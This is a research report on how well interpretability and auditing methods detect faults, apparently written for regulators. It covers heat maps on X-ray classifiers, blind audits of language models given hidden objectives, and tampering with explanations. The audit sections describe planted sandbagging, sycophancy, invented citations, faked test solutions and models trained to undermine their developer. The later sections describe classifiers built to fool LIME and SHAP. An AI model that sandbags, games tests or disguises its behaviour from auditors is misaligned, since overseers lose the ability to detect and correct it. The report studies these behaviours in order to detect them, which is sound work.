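A trojan is a fault that someone builds into a network so that a particular trigger produces a particular wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve in an image classifier. One made the network label almost any photograph containing a smiley emoji as a bullfrog. Four of the triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, and the team used these to test 16 attribution methods on two networks. They gave each method 100 images that contained a trigger and measured how well its attribution map matched the trigger's position.

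Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the output falls, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods, including plain gradients and a sampling version of Shapley values, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The test may have favoured occlusion, because covering square regions is well suited to finding square stickers. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

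This test was easier than real use, because a developer looking for an unknown trigger would not have images that contain it. The team therefore also tested nine methods that generate images from scratch to make the model give a chosen answer. They showed the results to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the true trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and even with the best single method, people were right less than 50% of the time. No method helped with triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as giving it the texture of jellybeans.

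It is unclear how much such failures count against a method. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that they tested only twelve trojans and relied on multiple-choice questions. But they also think real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because planting a fault tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the model's answer.

### Agreement with radiologists

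Medical studies of heat maps rarely use planted flaws. More often, they test whether the bright area matches where an expert sees disease. Arun and colleagues compared heat maps from eight methods with expert markings on public chest X-ray datasets. They scored the match from 0 to 1 using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a map highlights more of the marked region and less outside it.

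For collapsed lungs, XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions, scored highest of the attribution methods at 0.224. A network trained specifically to outline collapsed lungs scored 0.404. The team averaged all the expert outlines from the other films into a single mask and used it for every patient. That mask, which contained no information about the patient or the classifier, scored 0.142, and XRAI was the only attribution method that did significantly better. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.519 and the average mask scored 0.465.

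XRAI, however, failed the weight-randomisation test on both sets of films, because its maps for a fully scrambled network were too similar to those for the trained network. The method that agreed best with the experts was therefore among the least sensitive to what the network had learned. On the pneumonia films, SmoothGrad maps matched the experts' boxes better when the network's weights were randomised than when it was trained.

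*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew its own, which shows how far experts disagree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the methods. On average, its overlap with the reference was 27% worse than the second group's, and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often. The gap was widest for small or complex shapes, and for lung lesions the overlap was 76% worse. Grad-CAM overlapped the reference more than the second group did on two findings, consolidation (fluid-filled lung tissue) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue).

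The networks recognised films with support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, including chest drains, almost perfectly, scoring 0.969 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on a device in only 36% of cases. The networks may have recognised these films by something else, such as signs that the patient was in intensive care, or Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether poor matches come from the model or the method. A dark drain on a Grad-CAM map is therefore poor evidence that a classifier ignores drains.

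Grad-CAM also did poorly on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps of a conventional network without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none marked its core. The paper reports better results for the attention maps of the newer network it introduces.

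Even a perfect match with a radiologist's outline would not establish faithfulness, because the outline records what a person would do with the input, while faithfulness, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, concerns what the model does. If a classifier relies on a chest tube, a faithful map highlights the tube and scores badly against the outline of the collapsed lung, while an unfaithful map that always highlights the edge of the lung scores well. Arun and colleagues mention that their own measure would not cover the chest tube case. Comparison with an outline is a fair test for a product meant to show doctors where the disease is, but Arun and colleagues recommend that such products use a network trained for that purpose.

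### How heat maps helped to expose a real shortcut

The best evidence in favour of attribution comes from a study of a real fault. Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, typically taking the positive and negative films from different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network using 408 positive films, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and negative films from a single American hospital. Its predictive performance fell by half on films from Spain.

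To find out why, they used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, the edges of the film and the shoulders. The team also trained a second kind of network to make negative films look positive and vice versa. It changed the lungs, but also added and removed the side markers.

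They then tested the suspicion by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative film. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative film and fell to about 1/280 of their previous value for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative film's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive film's odds as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a film raised the odds about 700-fold.

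The study also shows why testing at another hospital is not enough. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, in images from both the training hospitals and new ones. If either feature is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a network that exploits it will pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explanation methods should be required before such models are used in clinics.

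Their results more firmly support the narrower conclusion that the maps suggested where to look and the swaps showed that the network used the markers. The researchers had good reason to expect a shortcut. According to an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), they suspected from the start that the scarcity of data on a new disease had led the networks to learn which dataset a film came from. They were also trying to find a fault, whereas a company seeking approval hopes to show that there is none. Nobody knows how many other shortcuts the maps missed, or how often similar maps would have led researchers to suspect a sound network.

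### Recent benchmarks

Many recent comparisons of attribution methods use removal tests instead of planted flaws. A removal test blanks out the parts of an image that an attribution map ranks highest and records how quickly the network's score or accuracy falls. It then repeats this on the original image, starting with the lowest-ranked parts, whose removal should make little difference at first. A larger gap between the two curves indicates a better ranking.

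One advantage of this test is that a company can run it on the classifier it wants to sell. In *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), the new method BiCAM had the largest gap of four methods for vision transformers, a newer type of image network. On a large set of everyday photographs it scored 0.382, compared with 0.369 for AGCAM, 0.340 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.269 for attention rollout. AGCAM was slightly better at finding the most important patches, but BiCAM had the larger gap because it was better at identifying the unimportant ones. *Learn to Rank* (2026) presents a method that learns to rank the parts of an image by importance. Such a method might do well only because its training resembles the test, so the paper adds three evaluations and reports an advantage there too.

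Which method ranks first can depend on details of the test. Testers who remove pixels must fill the gaps with, for example, black, blur or noise, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods is highly sensitive to this choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent, including one that checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output, which every complete method passes automatically. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) tests 15 methods on nine measures, but three of these give better scores to maps that stay inside the object's outline, so they have the same weakness as the comparison with radiologists. For language models, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that SHAP scores for internal features were weakly related to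 the size of each feature's effect and unrelated to its direction.

No method did best on every test. BiCAM was the best of a few methods at ranking patches, occlusion was best at locating a pasted trigger, and XRAI and Grad-CAM came closest to radiologists' outlines. The occlusion result is the most relevant to a claim about chest drains, because the testers knew what the network had learned.

### What a planted-flaw test can measure

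The likelihood ratio depends on how often people who see the maps pass a flawed model and how often they pass a sound one. Average similarity scores do not provide these rates, but a planted-flaw test could if the testers trained enough networks and recorded a verdict on each.

The X-ray company could train 60 copies of its classifier to rely on the drain and 60 not to, then show the maps to readers who did not know which was which. DeGrave and colleagues needed about five hours on one ordinary graphics card to train each of their networks, so training 120 would take about 25 days. If the readers caught all 60 flawed copies, the company could claim with 95% confidence that they would miss fewer than 5% of classifiers with this fault. The share of sound copies that the readers wrongly flagged would give the false-alarm rate.

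That figure would apply only to the drain. To estimate how often a method misses shortcuts in general, testers need many different faults, and a hundred images with the same trigger count as only one. By the calculation behind the rule of three, even a perfect record on the four triggers that Casper and colleagues used to test attribution would have been consistent with a miss rate as high as 53%. A perfect record on all twelve trojans would have lowered that limit to 22%.

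The calculation also assumes that the planted faults are a random sample of those that occur in practice. Testers can plant only faults they have thought of, and they tend to choose ones that are easy to make and to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a different kind of fault in COVIDx, a public set of COVID-19 X-rays, where positive and negative films differed in sharpness and contrast. These differences were detected using networks that were each trained to recognise one shortcut. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such differences. Sharpness is a property of the whole film, so a heat map has no one spot to highlight, and the attribution methods in the 2022 experiment did not reliably reveal even a blurred background. A company could therefore measure a high detection rate for drains, tags and pacemaker wires and still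 sell a classifier that relies on sharpness.

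## Experiments that test feature analysis and internal audits of language models

Many faults in language models cannot be pinned to one place in the text. A model might flatter its users, or slant its policy advice towards one country, without any single word looking wrong. Testers therefore cannot check whether a method marks the right spot, as they can when a heat map should mark a chest drain on an X-ray. Researchers who study these faults usually plant one in a model and test whether investigators who have not been told what it is can identify it.

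### Blind audits by people

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential blind audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. They first fine-tuned the model (trained it further on selected material) to give it the hidden objective of scoring well on the measures used in training, even where this was not what people wanted. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the audit as the company's only major exercise in which researchers worked extensively to make the fault hard to discover.

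The audit showed that people outside a project can find a well-hidden fault. It did not establish a 75% detection rate, because all four teams examined the same model and fault.

It is also unclear how much the interpretability tools contributed. In an online discussion of sparse autoencoders, Marks wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, had proved a good baseline (a simpler method used for comparison) in the audit. Marks concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than the team had realised. An approver who wants to know what a model has learned might therefore learn as much from searching its training data as from a list of its internal features.

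### Automated auditors

Human audits are slow, and the same people can't repeat one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions agreed with users who were wrong, some invented citations about AI safety, and some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also gave every version further training that made it less likely to disclose its behaviour.

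The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another language model judged at least one of them right. The team ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also generated varied inputs, and none of the three required access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often falsely reported faults and the agent wasted time on them.

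The results varied with how the team had trained the models. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the easiest group, tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the more robust training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the same tools than with chat alone. A developer who tested its tools only on the easiest group could honestly have reported a benefit that the tools don't provide on harder models.

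Features from a sparse autoencoder helped the agent in one case but not in another. In the easiest group, the agent noticed that a model was biased against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder's features, some of which concerned AI governance, it noticed the bias in 8, but with either of two tools that needed no internal access, it did so in 15. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The autoencoder identified clearly relevant features for the format of competition problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

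Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that newer agents may make better use of these tools. A more basic limit is that all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment did not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a sound model. Without that rate, a regulator cannot calculate how strongly a clean audit supports the conclusion that a model is sound.

### An audit with harmless models

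*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from harmless ones. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could, and a model that did this on a test of dangerous abilities might be deployed with too few safeguards. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had 160 person-hours to find out which ones. The second team could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the models' internal activity.

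The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In this small sample, the only model that passed the audit was a sandbagger. The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

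Probes were more useful than transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many tasks, but they also raised false alarms about harmless models with odd habits of speech. The auditors had trouble validating the probes during the exercise and did not know how far to trust them. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders after the exercise, when they knew the answers, and saw some promise. They warn that this later success is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won with this method.

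Training worked better than any of these methods. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so the technique was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A developer could train a model this way before measuring its abilities, and would then not need to show from its internals that it is not sandbagging.

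Taylor and colleagues give no general detection rates, because they had one team of auditors and, including an easier trial round, only ten models.

### Anthropic's four exercises

Anthropic audits its models before release. By April 2026, it had tested parts of that process in four exercises on models it had trained to misbehave. The audit missed the most recent model, which introduced bugs into code under conditions the audit did not reproduce. Anthropic says auditing succeeded in all the earlier exercises.

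A footnote gives the details, and the record is more mixed than that summary suggests. It describes four earlier pieces of work, so the company apparently does not count one of them as a separate exercise:

- Human investigators found the hidden objective in Claude Haiku 3.5.
- Automated auditors, working without people, identified 7 of 10 unusual behaviours that researchers had given Claude Sonnet 3.5 through written instructions. One of the three they missed was a passive form of sandbagging on research, which is relevant to the risks that the company was assessing.
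- Researchers trained four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 with realistic variants of the company's normal training process, and all four became subtly misaligned, meaning that they acted against their developer's intentions. The automated audit rated each of them as worse than a comparison model. A short manual review found behaviour in all four that would have triggered a major investigation, but it also found milder problems in the comparison models.
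- A person working with an automated auditor identified three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that researchers had trained to undermine Anthropic, though not to hide it. They did not flag either of two harmless models.

These samples are small. Even if the ten behaviours were a random sample of those that matter, 7 successes out of 10 would be consistent with a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%. Three successes out of three would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%, and two harmless models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well.

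Anthropic concluded that the latest failure was consistent with its existing view that the audit may miss behaviour that occurs rarely or never in both the audit and the company's trial use of the model. It added that a real model with this fault would do no harm unless the company began using it differently. Its separate monitoring of what models do had detected the harmful behaviour, and its checks on training data had flagged the material used to produce it. The company cites the exercises in an assessment that rates the overall risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low".

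This is a fair reading of the result, and a company that reports its own audit's failure gives readers useful information. But the failure means that a clean audit supports claims only about conditions similar to those the auditors tried. The argument that unusual conditions do not arise in the company's own use does not necessarily apply to customers, who may use the model differently. Most of the reassurance about this fault comes from monitoring rather than the audit.

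### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders may have helped auditors so little because auditors used them badly, or because the features do not match the concepts a model uses. Researchers have tested the second possibility by randomizing a network's weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for heat maps.

To score how interpretable a feature is, researchers usually have a language model read passages on which the feature is highly active and write a short description of it, such as "words about deadlines". A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. The feature gets a high score if the predictions are accurate.

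In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as features from the trained models, especially when the models were large. Scores fell almost to chance when they replaced the numbers representing each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared. The metrics therefore detect some structure, but much of it may be regularity in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

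The features differed in a way the score did not capture. In random networks, they tended to respond to one or a few words or word fragments. In trained networks, they became less tied to single words in the later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A developer who reports only that thousands of features have accurate descriptions has not shown that the features reflect what the model learned in training.

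Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find features that are known to exist. They created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four autoencoder designs on it. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were the most common ones.

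This is a serious weakness for safety work because the behaviour that worries a regulator may be rare. If a developer searches a sparse autoencoder for a feature that represents deception and finds none, the network may still have one. The artificial data were simpler than a real network's activity, since each feature occurred independently of the others, but Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder.

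They also tested real language models, comparing ordinary sparse autoencoders with partly random ones. In one version, training could move each feature's direction no more than about 37 degrees from a random starting point. The results were close on three common tests:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions from feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
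| Accuracy in identifying a concept from a feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test is a form of steering, in which the researchers might try to make a model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language. Success at this kind of editing shows that the edit changes the model's behaviour, which may be all that a particular safety claim requires. It does not show that a feature is one of the model's own units, because the partly random features did equally well.

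Training does contribute something, since the editing score fell to about 0.6 when Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions entirely at random. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A feature that is only roughly right could still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They expected a classifier that used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder to work well on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to learn irrelevant cues. They compared it with an ordinary linear probe, which uses all of the model's internal activity at one layer.

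The probe did better than classifiers based on a handful of autoencoder features. It scored above 0.999 on unfamiliar requests, where guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers were nearly perfect on familiar requests but worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of this and disappointing results elsewhere.

The autoencoder did help to find a shortcut in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected the data before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could reveal such shortcuts about as well. The same researchers recall in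 *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising to them until they found a strong baseline. A developer who stopped before finding such a baseline would have reported a benefit in good faith.

Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment did not test whether sparse autoencoders divide a model's activity into the right concepts, because even a perfect set of features might not make a better classifier. Marks also argued that a probe used only as a classifier should not count as interpretability, because nobody examines the direction it finds.

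In a safety case, a developer can use ordinary test results to support claims about a probe that flags harmful requests, such as its miss rate and false-alarm rate on new data. This doesn't require anyone to accept an account of how the model works internally. But the results only measure how well the probe detects harmful requests, and do not show that the model itself is free of harmful tendencies.

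### The case for statistical controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

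The paper recommends running the same analysis on a control, such as the same network with randomized weights. If B is the number of randomized networks and k is the number on which the analysis does at least as well as on the real one, then:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

A small p means that randomized networks rarely produce a result this good. If none of 20 randomized networks matches the real one's result, p is 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

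Suppose the X-ray company trains a probe that detects chest drains from its classifier's internal activity with 88% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. If the same kind of probe reaches between 80% and 85% on 20 randomized copies of the classifier, most of the first probe's success comes from information that any such network passes along from the image. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.048), but training the classifier added only 3 to 8 percentage points. A regulator would need to see the control results to know this.

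The controls require modest effort, since some need no retraining and can reuse recorded activity. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate ideas rather than test them, but a developer citing features in a safety case would need the controls.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the field's improvements so far, including random baselines, are statistical remedies. This is its response to the objection that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. The paper also acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test. Several incompatible explanations of a trained network may all pass it, as the work by Méloux and colleagues on small networks would suggest. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report how uncertain an explanation is and which alternatives remain.

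### Individual neurons

Some researchers now propose studying a network's own neurons, the individual units of its layers, instead of training a second network to find features. Most researchers had given up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued as a working hypothesis that the field had misread this evidence and that most neurons are understandable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that neurons can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable.

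*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports the same conclusion. It examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron responds to a question about the software John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it contributes the name "John" in both cases.

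A model can be hard to explain even if its individual neurons are readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous writer inneratom-ai points out that Goodfire's figures on how few neurons a model needs at a time come from a single model. In tests on 23 models, larger models needed a smaller share but a greater number of their neurons to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold, so explaining one output of the largest model would require accounting for many more neurons.

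The practical results are mixed but more encouraging than those for sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead.

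The unlearning result shows how a finding can count against a safety claim. A developer might report that a model no longer answers dangerous questions and infer that the knowledge is gone. Evidence from the neurons would give a regulator a specific reason to doubt that inference. Because neurons are part of the model, a regulator's experts could also examine the same units as the developer without first trusting a second network. The descriptions of what those units do would still need testing.

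### From planted faults to natural ones

Nearly all of these audits used faults that researchers had created on purpose, and such faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, whereas a fault that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. An auditor can also compare a fine-tuned model with the original, but if the fault arose in initial training, both models will have it and the comparison may reveal nothing.

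In other respects, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to sandbag directly, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that began sandbagging by accident might write out such reasoning where a monitor could read it, though it might also adapt to attempts to expose the sandbagging. Anthropic's four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 are probably the closest to natural cases, because their training resembled the company's normal process. The audit singled out all four, but four models from one company are limited evidence for a general claim.

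An audit's failures on planted faults are more likely to apply to natural faults than its successes are. If an audit misses a planted fault, it could also miss a natural fault of the same kind. Finding a planted fault shows that the method can work, but not what share of natural faults it would catch.

The difference could be large. The earlier heat-map example assumed that 10% of models are flawed and that 95% of sound ones are cleared. Under the same assumptions, if an audit catches 70% of faults, as Anthropic's automated auditors did with their ten behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 3.4%. If it catches only 22%, the average on the hardest models in AuditBench, the chance falls to 8.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which models will have faults most like those of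 future systems.

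## Experiments in which the developer manipulates or selects the explanation

The researchers who ran the interpretability methods in the planted-flaw tests wanted accurate results, but a company seeking approval may want a particular answer. The company also often chooses the model, method and examples that it files. Researchers have tested how far such a company can mislead a regulator, either by tampering with a model so that its explanations look harmless or by choosing the most favourable explanation available.

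### Models built to look harmless

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier and must let a regulator query it using LIME or SHAP. Both methods make many altered copies of an input, record the model's outputs on them and fit a simple formula to the results. These copies often look unlike real records, so the team built classifiers that recognised most of them and gave unbiased outputs on them, while deciding real cases by race or gender alone. Some car makers cheated on emissions tests in much the same way, with software that recognised the test.

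The table shows how often race or gender was no longer ranked as the most important input, and how often the classifier built to hide its bias from SHAP made the same decision as the biased original.

| Data | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same decision as the original (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates in American communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
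| German loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The disguise against LIME did not change any decisions on the test cases. The disguise against SHAP changed 9–25% of them, because it misclassified some real records as artificial. A classifier disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP, and one disguised against SHAP fooled LIME only to varying degrees. A regulator therefore gains some protection by running the analysis with a method that the company could not predict. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for both methods.

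Developers can also alter heat maps by training a network further. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three standard image classifiers to keep their accuracy but produce different maps. In one experiment, they made Grad-CAM highlight the edges of the picture in 82–97% of 10,000 test images, depending on the network, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Grad-CAM had passed the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, so passing that test does not protect a method against tampering.

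Other manipulations were harder. In pictures containing both an elephant and a fire engine, the team tried to swap the explanations for the two. They succeeded on about 95% of images with one combination of network and explanation method, but almost never on another network. Fooling SmoothGrad convincingly lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, even on a lenient measure, and a regulator would probably notice a drop that large.

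Heo and colleagues say that a regulator could not detect such tampering without the original model or the training data. But one of their results suggests a check that needs only the altered model. In a removal test on one manipulated network, the areas highlighted on its new map mattered less to its predictions than areas chosen at random. The network still relied on much the same parts of the picture as before. A regulator who ran this test would learn that the map was wrong, but not what the tampering had hidden.

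Developers can also manipulate feature visualisation, in which researchers generate an image that activates one unit of a network as strongly as possible and treat it as a picture of what the unit detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered a network so that its visualisations showed whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while its units responded to photographs almost exactly as before. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second technique, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly identical visualisations, with no loss of accuracy.

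Geirhos and colleagues say that such sabotage "may rarely be plausible" and present it mainly as a proof of concept. They also found that in the first two-thirds of an unaltered network's layers, a visualisation of an object such as a cat produced activity about as different from that produced by real cat photographs as photographs of unrelated things did. They recommend visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming claims about it.

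Sparse autoencoders can give misleading results even when the model is unmodified. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input could alter the concepts an autoencoder reported while barely changing the language model's own activity. This worked in most of the scenarios tested. Anyone who writes the inputs could exploit this, including a developer choosing prompts for a filing. A regulator should therefore check whether a reported feature stays active when the wording changes slightly.

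These experiments establish that tampering is possible, but a success rate of 90% measures how well a technique worked when researchers tried it, not how many companies would try it. Tampering also requires someone to decide to deceive the regulator, and it leaves altered code or weights that an investigator might find. A developer can select a favourable explanation without deciding to deceive anyone or altering any code or weights.

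### Choosing among explanations of the same model

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. They left a biased model unchanged and used a program to generate short lists of rules that imitated it. The program favoured lists that treated two groups more equally, and the researchers picked the most convenient one. They measured unfairness as the difference in how often the two groups received a given prediction.

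For a model that predicted income, the difference between men and women was 0.13. The chosen rule list had a difference of 0.058 and still agreed with the model on 91% of people. For a model that predicted reoffending, the difference between racial groups was 0.17. The rule list chosen for that model had a difference of 0.080 but agreed with it on only 75% of people. A regulator who can query the model could measure these disagreements.

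Explanations of single decisions were easier to manipulate so that the model looked fair. The experiment covered 2,634 women for whom the income model had made the unfavourable prediction. For each woman, the program found rules that gave the same prediction and showed no difference between men and women among similar people. A woman who sees only the explanation of her own case could not tell that the model treats women worse overall.

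The 2019 experiments suggested that such rules fit new people slightly less well, which might have made them detectable. However, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that misleading explanations can also justify later unfair decisions and can carry over to other models. They concluded that detection would be difficult in practice. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes one check that compares how closely the rules match the model for different groups. A large gap is suspicious, but any imperfect imitation will have some gap, and no check can rule out fairwashing in general.

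A company can select a favorable explanation without special software, because standard methods often disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements, and compared six attribution methods. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches similarly (correlation 0.90), but the pixel rankings of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were unrelated (correlation 0.001).

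The team also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked SHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and the least popular method 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one result matched their intuition better. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring a property such as faithfulness. The sample is small, but it shows how selective reporting can arise without dishonesty. For example, staff who expect their X-ray classifier to use the lungs may sincerely prefer the method whose maps are brightest there.

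Conflicting explanations may also all be true. In an example from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), a bank that favours one demographic group rejects an applicant from another. The bank could say that the applicant would have received the loan as a member of the favoured group, or that the applicant would have received it with twice the income. The second explanation may be correct, but it hides the discrimination.

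Requiring several methods to agree is only a partial remedy, because a developer can train a model so that different methods give more similar explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes this to help users, but agreement that a developer has trained for is not independent confirmation.

### Searching for a model with the wanted explanation

Many models can fit the same data equally well and still rely on different inputs. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) tested how easily an analyst could search among such models for the explanation they wanted. They trained a standard model on each of 23 public datasets and noted which input SHAP ranked highest. They then ran an automated tool for an hour per dataset to look for more accurate models. The input stayed in the top three for all of these models in about a third of the datasets, and dropped out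 for nearly all of them in a similar share.

A search aimed at both high accuracy and the desired ranking was much faster. It succeeded within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes on 14 of those. In a larger experiment, the team tried to reduce the importance of 92 inputs and found no suitable model for 20 of them. On heart disease records, some models were more accurate than the original but reversed the apparent effect of height.

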